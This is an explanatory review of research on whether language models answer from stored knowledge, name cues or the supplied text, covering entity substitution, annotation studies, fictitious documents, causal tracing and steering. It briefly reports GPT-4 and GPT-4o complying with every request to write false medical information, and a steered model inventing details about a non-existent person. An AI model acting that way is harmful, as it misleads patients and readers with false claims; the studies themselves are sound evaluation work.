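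In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the name's ending dominated for 120 drugs (18%) and the whole name for 115 (18%). For 384 (59%), the model's answer to the real name wasn't reliably different from its answer to a nonsense name. On yes-or-no questions about using the drug for a condition, the ending dominated for 12% of drugs and the whole name for 26%. In the multiple-choice test, the model relied more on the ending for rarer drugs, though the correlation was weak (−0.21).

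Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) points out that relying on the ending of a drug's name isn't necessarily a problem, because endings encode the drug's class. It becomes a problem for facts that differ within a class. For example, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confused antazoline with naphazoline and described the wrong drug's mechanism.

Asking a model to explain its answer rarely reveals the cue. For 70 real drugs where the name's ending dominated the answer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct picked the right definition without mentioning the ending in 53 cases, and mentioned the ending in only three.

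### Three explanations of a flipped answer

Pythia-12B answered that David Guetta is a DJ but that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. The model may not have learned that Jack Back is Guetta. It may have learned this but failed to retrieve his occupation when the question used the pseudonym. Or it may have guessed "DJ" in the first place. The change in answer is consistent with all three explanations, but further probe questions can distinguish them.

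| Explanation | Can it say who Jack Back is? | Is it right when the question says that Jack Back is David Guetta? | Does it give the same answer for an invented name with similar cues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the alias | No | Yes | No |
| It knows the alias but doesn't retrieve the fact | Yes | Yes | No |
| The first answer was a guess | Either | Probably, because the original cue is back | Often |

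Asking a model who Jack Back is helps show whether it doesn't know the alias or knows it but fails to retrieve the fact. Nishida and colleagues tried a yes-or-no version on Pythia-12B, with questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. The model barely distinguished true pairs from false ones, answering yes to 33% of the former and 29% of the latter. It did no better with spelling variants, even though these hardly affected its factual answers. Pythia-12B may be bad at yes-or-no questions, in which case the test doesn't measure whether it knows the alternative names. Some of the false pairs were also made by changing one letter of a name, and it's debatable whether "no" is the right answer when the question is whether such a name is a misspelling. An open question asking for the person's usual name would be a better test.

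If the model does know the alias, it still has to identify Jack Back as Guetta and then recall Guetta's occupation. Models often fail such two-step questions when they have to answer directly. A tester can check for this by asking the model to write down the usual name before it answers. If the answer is then right, the model knew both facts but failed to connect them the first time.

Newer models also seem to store facts that they can't always retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. With reasoning,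 models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

However, the two standards aren't equally strict. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because answers about the same fact aren't independent. The study also varied the wording and direction of the questions rather than the entity's name, so it shows that failed retrieval is a plausible cause of flips, but not how many flips result from it.

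A model that knows two names refer to the same entity may not use that knowledge. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can match brand and generic drug names almost perfectly, complied with all 50 requests to write false medical information that treated a drug's two names as different drugs. This may reflect instruction-following more than a failure of recall, since the requests told the models what to write.

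To find out whether the first answer was a guess, the tester has to use a name that the model knows nothing about but that keeps the cue, as Mo and colleagues did with the invented name "dimicillin". If the model gives the same answer for the invented name, it could have reached its original answer without knowing anything about the entity, but it might still have known the fact. If the answer changes, the cue probably wasn't enough by itself, though the invented name may have lacked some other cue that the real one contains.

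Gao and colleagues also checked for guesses by replacing the drug's name in 626 questions with a description of what it treats and how it works. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right answer 85.3% of the time but identified the drug only 23.6% of the time, so most of its right answers didn't depend on identifying the drug. Some were probably sound inferences from the description, and others may have come from cues in the answer options.

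## Replacing the names in a text the model is given

Asking about Pelé under his birth name doesn't change the right answer, but when a model has to answer from a text, testers can change the right answer by editing the text. For example, they could edit a passage about the First World War so that the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany, then ask who the United States fought in that war. If the model answers Germany, it didn't get that answer from the passage. Replacing one entity's name with another while keeping the rest of the question or text fixed is called *entity substitution*.

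Stored knowledge is the proper source for answering a closed-book question, but relying on it is a shortcut when the model is given a text to answer from. This matters in practice because people often give a model a document containing information outside its stored knowledge, such as a company's rules or this week's news.

### Passages with a swapped answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made such passages automatically. They took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. Most of their tests used T5, a model with up to 11 billion parameters, which they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage, using questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search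 queries.

They kept only the questions that the model got right with the original passage. Then they counted how often it gave the original answer (*p*ₒ) and how often the substitute (*p*ₛ) after the swap, and calculated a *memorisation ratio*:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

The table gives the ratio for four sets of questions, before and after a remedy that added passages with swapped answers to the training data.

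| Questions | Memorisation ratio | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New, with an answer that occurs in the training questions | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New, with an answer that doesn't occur there | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| From NewsQA, a set about news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The model mostly fell back on answers it had seen while being trained to answer questions. The 1.5% may be so low only because the model had no stored answer to fall back on. Longpre and colleagues checked that it could answer when given the original passage, but not that it could answer without one. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio can't distinguish a model that follows the text from one that never knew the original answer.

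The ratio also leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute. A model that gave each of those 10% of the time and something else the other 80% would have a ratio of 50%. This matters because T5 seldom gave the substitute more than half of the time. In a sample of 40 of its other answers, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, "El Pollo Loco" means "the crazy chicken", but after a swap made it mean "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". So a swap can lead a model to a wrong answer without causing it to recall the original fact.

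Larger models relied on memory more. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. It also rose when the training passages were less relevant, which makes sense because a model learns to ignore passages that often lack the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a system trained with several passages per question. How much a model relies on a text therefore depends heavily on its training. The remedy in the table also raised accuracy on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, but accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%.

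### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Stored knowledge can also affect a task that seems to need no facts at all. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one sentence follows from another. "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", for instance. The researchers then replaced the first sentence with a random one about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion is still true, but it no longer follows. (In a manual check, 9.6% of the random sentences happened to support the conclusion anyway.)

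They also asked each model, separately, whether the conclusion was true. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to accept that a conclusion followed from a random premise if it had judged the conclusion true. The figure was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

Next, the researchers replaced the names in the original sentence pairs. This doesn't change which inferences are valid, because anyone who exports tons of something exports it. The table shows the share of valid inferences that each model accepted.

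| Names | Example of a conclusion | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports rice | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Type labels | location X exports food Y | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare real names | Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common real names | Helsinki exports Granny Smith | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more text about an entity a model was trained on, the less capable it is of drawing new inferences about that entity. Their figures don't quite support this, because the models also accepted fewer invalid inferences with common names. The share of GPT-3.5's acceptances that were correct rose from 62.4% with the original names to 68.8% with common ones. If half of the inferences in the test are valid, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted about 56% of the invalid ones with the original names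 and 25% with common names, and its overall accuracy hardly changed (68% and 65%). The change was mainly that it accepted fewer inferences of both kinds. A model would show this pattern, without any loss of ability, if it relied on stored knowledge to accept plausible conclusions and reject implausible ones. Nothing in its training data about Helsinki, for example, suggests that the city exports apples.

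The clearest evidence comes from cue-conflict questions, where the model's belief about the conclusion favored the wrong answer. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when its belief agreed with the right answer and 10.8 when it didn't. When type labels replaced the names, it scored 67.1 and 18.8. The gap narrowed but remained large, so remembered facts about particular entities can't explain all of it. Perhaps statements that are true of real entities also sound more plausible in general.

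Hiding the names removed one shortcut but made the models rely more on another, word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply. "Sprint" implies "run", for example, but not the reverse. A model can therefore often guess correctly by accepting an inference whenever the first sentence uses the rarer phrase. With type labels and random premises, where the right answer was almost always no, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an inference that fitted this pattern. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite approach to hiding names by having the model generate factual alternative versions of the question as extra evidence.

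### Texts that contradict or omit what the model knows

These experiments used models that are now several years old. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October 2026. They studied annotation, in which a researcher has a model label texts, for example with the occupation of the person described. If the text names a famous actor but doesn't mention any work, the label "actor" is true of the famous person but has no support in the text, so the correct label is "cannot determine".

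They started with the 1,000 most viewed Wikipedia articles about people and dropped five that weren't about an individual. For each of the remaining 995 figures, they made up to four control names:

- one with the same first name and a different surname
- one with the same surname and a different first name
- a near miss, one letter away from the full name
- an unrelated invented name that matched the figure's region and gender.

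They excluded control names that belonged to other notable people. Each notable person's name and its control names appeared in short texts that were identical except for the name, so any difference between the labels had to come from the name.

The models had to label a person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. One kind of text stated facts that contradicted the famous person's real ones, such as that the person was a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Another kind only implied such facts, for example by giving a birth year. A third kind gave no relevant facts, and might mention only that the person had joined a community choir.

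All three models identified between 93% and 99% of the famous people from their names alone. Yet across 1,990 texts per model with famous names, no model gave a remembered label when the text contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 6% of the occupations wrong when the text only implied them, but its wrong answers didn't match the famous person's occupation.

When the text contained no relevant facts, Claude and Gemini still gave no remembered occupations, ages or countries, but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes did. It gave the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time and never gave the same label for an invented name. The difference between famous and invented names was 14.9 percentage points for age and 6.8 for country. In one case, the text stated only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, and the model labelled her occupation as entertainment.

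GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels to famous names, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so a researcher who checked the labels against an encyclopedia would find almost nothing wrong.

The control names show that the model was responding to the particular person. Names that shared only a first name or surname with the figure produced no remembered labels, and near misses produced them about 1% of the time. Wang and Song also report no effect for the figures that GPT-5.6 Luna hadn't recognised, but there were only 14. Even at the usual rate, 14 names would produce no remembered labels about 7% of the time by chance.

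The effect was 30.7 points for the occupations of people who drew steady attention on Wikipedia over the year, and 7.3 points for people who drew attention for only a single month. Total page views made no clear difference. People with lasting fame have presumably appeared in more of the model's training text than people whose fame is recent, which would make their occupations easier to recall.

The two kinds of text differ in whom they seem to describe, as well as in whether they conflict with memory. A plumber in Winnipeg called Sheryl Crow is obviously not the singer, so a model can set aside what it knows about the singer without choosing between text and memory, whereas a Sheryl Crow who likes gardening may well be the singer. The passage about the United States and Taiwan can't be read as describing a different event, because there was only one First World War. The absence of remembered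 labels here therefore doesn't show that current models obey a text when it conflicts with memory and use memory only to fill gaps, or that they would accept a false statement about an event they know.

### Incentives, ratings and remedies

Wang and Song repeated the test with one sentence added to the instructions. They told the model to work as fast as it could, warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed, or promised a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". The table shows how many percentage points more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered label for famous names than for invented ones.

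| Label | Standard instructions | Speed | Threat of removal | Bonus for specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

A bonus for specific labels unsurprisingly produces more of them. The threat is more worrying, because a researcher might add such a sentence to get more careful work. The instruction is to be accurate, with no mention of the text, and a remembered fact about a famous person is nearly always accurate. Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points under all of these instructions.

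Famous names also affected a judgement that has no single correct answer. The models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, using only a short note. When the note mentioned only hobbies, replacing an ordinary name with a famous one raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08, and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.22, from 4.70. Claude gave almost everyone a 5. Gemini had made no errors on the labelling test, so a famous name can still affect the judgement of a model that never states a remembered fact.

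The researchers had set aside 695 of the 995 figures to check patterns they found in the other 300. Gemini's rating increase held up in the 695. GPT-5.6 Luna's increase was smaller there, at 0.15 points, and wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.14). A sentence about once meeting a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was sparse but lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed. So irrelevant names can change ratings in directions that would be hard to predict.

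Two remedies each removed GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered labels entirely. One reminded the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. Its success supports the idea that the model had taken the texts to be about the celebrities. The reminder was true in the experiment, but in ordinary text a person called Sheryl Crow often is the singer. It also made the model too cautious about gender, lowering accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts whose pronouns revealed the person's gender.

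The other remedy replaced each name with "[PERSON]". This makes the texts for famous and invented names identical, so any difference in results between them has to disappear. It raised accuracy on gender to 100% in all three models, because the pronouns remained and the names could no longer mislead the models. However, software has to find every name in the text, and a study that needs to know who the person is, or what a name suggests about them, can't use the masked version. A researcher can also label each text with and without the name and compare the labels. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two labels differed for 12.5% of texts, and using the label from the masked version in those cases raised accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, with twice as many queries.

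### Whole documents about invented entities

In a longer document, changing one name often doesn't hide the subject, because other details still identify it. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, replaced almost all of these details. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics and wrote 12 questions for each. Then they made ten fictitious versions of every document, with invented names and new numbers and dates.

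Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and marked the parts to replace, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking its work. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed changes. The new names had to be pronounceable and absent from Wikipedia and the web. Written rules kept each document consistent. For example, events had to stay in the same order, and if an article gave a total number of casualties, the new numbers of dead and injured had to add up to it.

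Some questions ask for a fact stated in the document, and others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or durations, or another kind of inference. For each of the four types, the researchers wrote one question per document whose answer changes with the replacement, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the document doesn't answer. The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 and 35 billion), Gemma 4 (26 billion), Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of OLMo-3-7B.

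Every model's average accuracy on the reasoning questions whose answer changes fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 points. The table shows the smallest and largest change for each type of question, in percentage points.

| Question type | Answer changes with the replacement | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the document | −9.3 to −1.9 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| Arithmetic | −7.2 to −1.4 | −3.7 to +2.5 |
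| Dates and durations | −15.6 to −2.6 | −11.1 to +2.3 |
| Other inference | −15.7 to −7.4 | −5.4 to +0.5 |

The most-quoted figure, a drop of up to 15.7%, is for one small model (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct) on one type of question. Across all question and answer types, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, had a modest drop from 95.7% to 92.3%, which still means 78% more errors.

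Models also lost accuracy on questions whose answer they only had to find and copy, so the problem isn't confined to reasoning. They lost much less when the answer was a word that hadn't changed. This suggests that, at least in this simple task, invented names do harm mainly when they are the answer. Models may do better on the real document partly because they already know the answer, though an invented name may also just be harder to reproduce.

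The questions that a document doesn't answer resemble Wang and Song's texts without relevant facts. If models filled such gaps from memory, they should have declined to answer more often when the document was fictitious, but the results were mixed. On the unanswerable reasoning questions, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did 4.2 points better with fictitious documents, the version trained to write out a chain of thought did 5.5 points worse, and most other models hardly changed.

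Tighidet and colleagues report that models' mistakes on fictitious documents rarely repeat the original fact, with rates of 1.0% to 3.2% for the reasoning questions. If models recalled the answer instead of reasoning, such repeats should be common. One question asks how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" in 1938 and the founding of its current system of government in 1949. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. The disguised country is evidently France, where the answer would be 14 (1944 to 1958), so the model hadn't simply recalled it.

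These percentages probably understate how often a wrong answer repeats the original fact. In a later test, the researchers averaged the rate over all questions and counted a question as zero if the model never got it wrong, which lowers the figure for accurate models. They seem to have done the same in the main test, because the 1.0% reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on copying questions would otherwise be less than half of one of its 41 wrong answers. If so, the 2.0% reported for reasoning questions could mean that about 2% to 19% of its 325 wrong answers repeated the original fact. Even at 19%, direct recall would not explain most of the errors, so the researchers' main conclusion still holds.

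The later test kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates, in case invented names had stopped the models from recalling anything. The rates, averaged the same way, were still only 2% to 3%.

In another version, the researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of the names and numbers. In six of the seven models tested, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% were replaced, then rose slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.9% with 80% replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. A partly changed document attaches false facts to familiar names, which may cause more errors than a wholly invented one. But the increases were all under one percentage point and could be due to chance.

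It isn't clear which part of the replacement lowers accuracy. On questions whose answer stays the same, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the numbers and dates changed. Qwen3.5-35B showed the reverse pattern, with a clear loss of 4.5 points from new numbers and dates. The difficulty of reading invented names can't explain that loss, because numbers and dates aren't unfamiliar words. A chain of thought didn't remove the effect either. The OLMo model that writes one was more accurate on both the original and the altered documents, but the gap between them was slightly larger.

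### When the replacement removes the question

MemoReason's rules were meant to keep the questions answerable. Without such rules, a model may do worse simply because the new text lacks information it needs. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy people lose when they remove names from a prompt to protect privacy; the study wasn't designed to test shortcuts. Their software replaced each name with a numbered label, so that "London" became "location 1" throughout, and restored the names in the model's answer before scoring it. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, on eleven benchmarks.

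On RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. This drop does not prove that the model had been answering from memory, because the individual examples show that the software often removed information any reader would need. One question, from another benchmark, gives the price of the euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asks what happened to the currency. With both prices hidden, nobody could tell whether the euro rose or fell. Another asks which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, and it became a question about an unnamed place.

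In a third example, labels replaced the Earth and the Sun in a question about solar eclipses, and the model chose the wrong option. Deußer and colleagues treat this as another case where the answer was lost. But anyone who guesses which two bodies the labels stand for can still find the answer, because only one option has the Moon blocking anything. The model may therefore be at fault, though one has to read the question to see this.

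The number of names replaced doesn't predict how much the score drops. MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, averages 67 mentions of names per question, close to RGB's 79. Yet GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 on MuSR both with the original names and with numbered labels in their place. The names in MuSR presumably serve mainly to tell people and things apart, which numbered labels do equally well. Labels that don't distinguish between entities lowered the score considerably, to 0.58 when every city became just "city" and to 0.52 when every name became the same blank.

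The study concludes that more capable models depend more on specific names, because their scores fell the most. But those models also started with the highest scores. On RGB, the five models scored between 0.53 and 0.82 with the original names and between 0.31 and 0.39 without them. If removing the names makes most of the questions unanswerable, all the models will end up with similar scores, and the best models' scores will drop the most.

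### Conditions for a fair substitution

A change in the answer counts as evidence about stored knowledge only if the replacement is of the same type as the original. Longpre and colleagues also tried swaps across types. When they put a name where a date or number belonged, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. A reader has good reason to distrust a passage that gives "Mary Quant" as a year, so these swaps test whether the model notices nonsense. Swaps within a broad type such as "place" or "person" can also produce nonsense, as when one of Longpre and colleagues' automatic swaps created a "His Airness River".

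The new name should also be comparable to the old one in fame, origin and anything else that could act as a cue. GPT-3.5 accepted valid inferences 11 points less often with common names than with rare ones, though the names were irrelevant to the question. Wang and Song's four controls are a good example to follow, because each keeps a different part of the original name. If only the full name has an effect, the cause can't be the gender the first name suggests or the country the surname suggests.

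The edited text must still support the answer, and the simplest way to check is to have people answer from it. When Longpre and colleagues did this, graders picked the intended answer 82% of the time after a swap and 91% of the time with the original passages. It isn't fair to expect a model to follow the text where people couldn't.

The edit must not make the text contradict itself. The test may deliberately set the text against the model's memory, but if the text also contradicts itself, the question has no correct answer. Descriptions can cause this problem as easily as numbers. If an article calls its subject the greatest sprinter, that description identifies one real person and clashes with an invented name. Tighidet and colleagues therefore softened such phrases. They also found 15 subtly faulty questions in one late check, about 1.4% of the set at that point, and some of the differences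 they measured are hardly larger than that.

Finally, the test needs a control for unfamiliar wording. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, T5 gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Many of those answers were variants of the right name that strict scoring counted as different, but the rest show that a new name can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Researchers could measure this effect by making the same replacements in texts about real entities so obscure that the model has no stored knowledge of them. If accuracy fell by 8 points for famous entities and by 5 for obscure ones, only about 3 points of the first drop could be attributed to stored knowledge.

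## What happens inside a model when it recalls or guesses a fact

Researchers who look only at a model's answers struggle to tell knowledge from a shortcut when both lead to the same answer, as they do for Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also examine its intermediate calculations, change one and see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses small open models.

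### Causal tracing

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of *layers*. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers. Each layer updates the lists in two steps. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the list at the last token determines which token the model predicts next. An *internal state* is the list at one token after one layer, or the output of one of the two steps.

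Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how much one internal state contributes to an answer. It requires three runs of the model, which Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, set out clearly:

1. In the *clean run*, the model completes a sentence such as "Tokyo is the capital of", and the researchers record its internal states and the probability it gives to "Japan".
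2. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Tokyo". The model can no longer tell which city the sentence is about, so "Japan" becomes less likely.
3. In the *restored run*, they keep the noise but set one internal state back to its value from the clean run, and check how far the probability of "Japan" recovers.

The recovery can be expressed as a share of what the noise took away:

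normalised effect = (*P*restored − *P*corrupted) / |*P*clean − *P*corrupted|

If the probability of "Japan" is 0.6 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 in the restored run (invented values), restoring that one state recovers 60% of the lost probability. Researchers repeat this for every layer and token, then average the results over many sentences to see where restoration helps most.

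Meng's team traced 1,209 sentences that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. Restoring the MLP output in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had an especially large effect. They concluded that these MLPs recall facts about the subject. This conclusion assumes that the model had recalled the answers rather than guessed them, but the team knew only that the answers were correct.

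### Separating recall from shortcuts

Saynova and colleagues re-examined those 1,209 completions and found 510 that could have come from a shortcut. The wording alone suggested the answer in 335, a person's name did in 155, and both did in 20. A sentence about someone who "professionally plays the sport of ice", for instance, will end in "hockey" whoever the person is. In 22 of the 1,209 cases, corrupting the subject even made the original answer more likely. They also found 365 completions about entities with so few Wikipedia page views that GPT-2 XL had probably not memorised the fact. The two groups overlap, and only 478 completions were in neither.

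To get cleaner examples, they developed PRISM, a method for building a separate test set for each model. It sorts predictions by three criteria:

- **Fact completion:** the sentence leaves out the last part of a fact, and the model fills the gap with the right type of thing, such as a place for a birthplace.
- **Confidence:** the same answer is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the sentence.
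- **No shortcut:** the entity is popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact, and no filter detects a cue.

Three filters detect cues. Two come from LAMA-UHN, one checking whether the answer appears in the subject's name and the other whether the model associates the answer with a person's name. The third replaces the subject with a word like "he" or "it" and checks whether the answer is still among the model's top ten predictions.

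The criteria produce four types of prediction. The table gives an example of each from GPT-2 XL, with the number of examples in its test set.

| Type | How PRISM selects it | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | An ordinary sentence that doesn't call for a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in *the*" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | An answer about an obscure entity that appears for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia*" (the right answer is Berlin) | 3,282 |
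| Shortcut | A confident answer about an invented entity, with one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of *Japan*" | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | A confident, correct answer about a popular entity, with no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore*" | 1,322 |

The shortcut examples are convincing because they use invented names. Saynova and colleagues took the names from a name generator and checked that none matched an entity in Wikidata. A model can't have memorised Hirashima Hideyoshi's citizenship, so if it confidently answers "Japan", the answer must come from something else.

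Researchers applied causal tracing to three older models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. In exact recall, the causal effect peaked clearly in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, as Meng's team had found. In guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the sentence mattered most. Shortcut predictions showed no clear peak at any token. However, when the researchers used a second method, which translates internal states into words, they found that these predictions emerged mainly in late MLPs at the last token.

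When the researchers mixed examples of exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork in equal parts, the average result looked much like the result for exact recall alone. A pattern that seems to describe how a model produces facts in general can therefore come from the exact recall examples, which are only a third of the total.

They also blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token, in nine layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It had little effect on shortcuts. This is expected when the answer comes from the wording, but a model needs the name to infer Japan from Hirashima Hideyoshi. In that case, the information may have reached the last token through the words in between, or through layers outside the blocked range.

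The traces differ enough that a small neural network could identify the type of a prediction from them with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests a way to check how a model reached a single answer, which comparisons of accuracy can't do. But the network may partly have learned to distinguish invented names from real ones.

The labels it learned from are also estimates. Page views are a poor guide to how often obscure entities occur in training text. The name filter flagged the large majority of the 205 people among the original 1,209 completions, and GPT-2 XL may well have memorised some of those facts. The filters also miss cues. They found none in 1,771 confident predictions that GPT-2 XL made about invented entities. One of these was that "Nina Schopenhauer" works in philosophy, presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

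Confidence may also explain some of the differences. The main traces used the predictions with the highest probabilities, but the last token mattered more among predictions with low probabilities. The 1,322 examples of exact recall in GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts in different wordings, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,322 separate facts would.

The location of recall may also vary between models. Choe and colleagues traced 100 correct completions in each of 17 models. Early MLPs at the subject's last token mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They took their sentences from the same collection as Meng's team and didn't separate recall from shortcuts, so some of the difference could come from different mixes of the two. Either way, a trace pattern that indicates recall in Llama can't be assumed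 to indicate it in Qwen.

### Shortcuts about familiar entities

PRISM's shortcut examples are about people and places that don't appear in the model's training data. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace was trained on a great deal of text about Obama, and gives the wrong answer because it associates the two names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's internal computation differs between this kind of error and recall.

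Researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 to complete 12,293 facts from Wikidata. To find out how much each answer depended on the subject, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

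Associated errors relied on the same layers and tokens as correct answers, and existing error-detection methods were poor at distinguishing the two. The study scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random error as more likely to be wrong than a random correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama, the methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated errors, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones. A model trained to decline instead of making these errors declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

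The similarity is partly a result of the labelling, because an error counted as associated only if it depended strongly on the subject. Cheang and colleagues reply that corrupting the subject's internal states, which played no part in the labelling, also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. This evidence is not fully independent, since an answer that depends on attention to the subject will probably depend on the subject's states too. Still, over a thousand of Llama's errors were hard to detect from its internal states.

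This limits the use of the PRISM results. An internal trace may show that a model is guessing about an unfamiliar person from their name. It is much less likely to show that a model is answering from an association with someone famous, because retrieving an association and retrieving a fact seem to work in much the same way. Errors from these associations were also concentrated among well-known subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular group and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

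### Recognising an entity

Recognising an entity is different from recalling a fact about it. Most people recognise Obama's name, but fewer can say which year he entered the Senate. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of recognition inside Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact they asked about wrong. They acknowledge that a model can sometimes guess such facts, so some entities labelled as known may not be.

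To examine the internal states, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that breaks each state into a few components, called *features*, from a large dictionary. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. The best features were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. One was active for the name Michael Jordan, and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film title "20 Angry Men".

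They then tested whether these features affect the model's answers, by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the internal state:

new state = old state + α × direction

The chosen value of α made the addition about twice as large as the state itself. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-entity feature had the opposite effect, but it was weaker overall. In one case, the model made up details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

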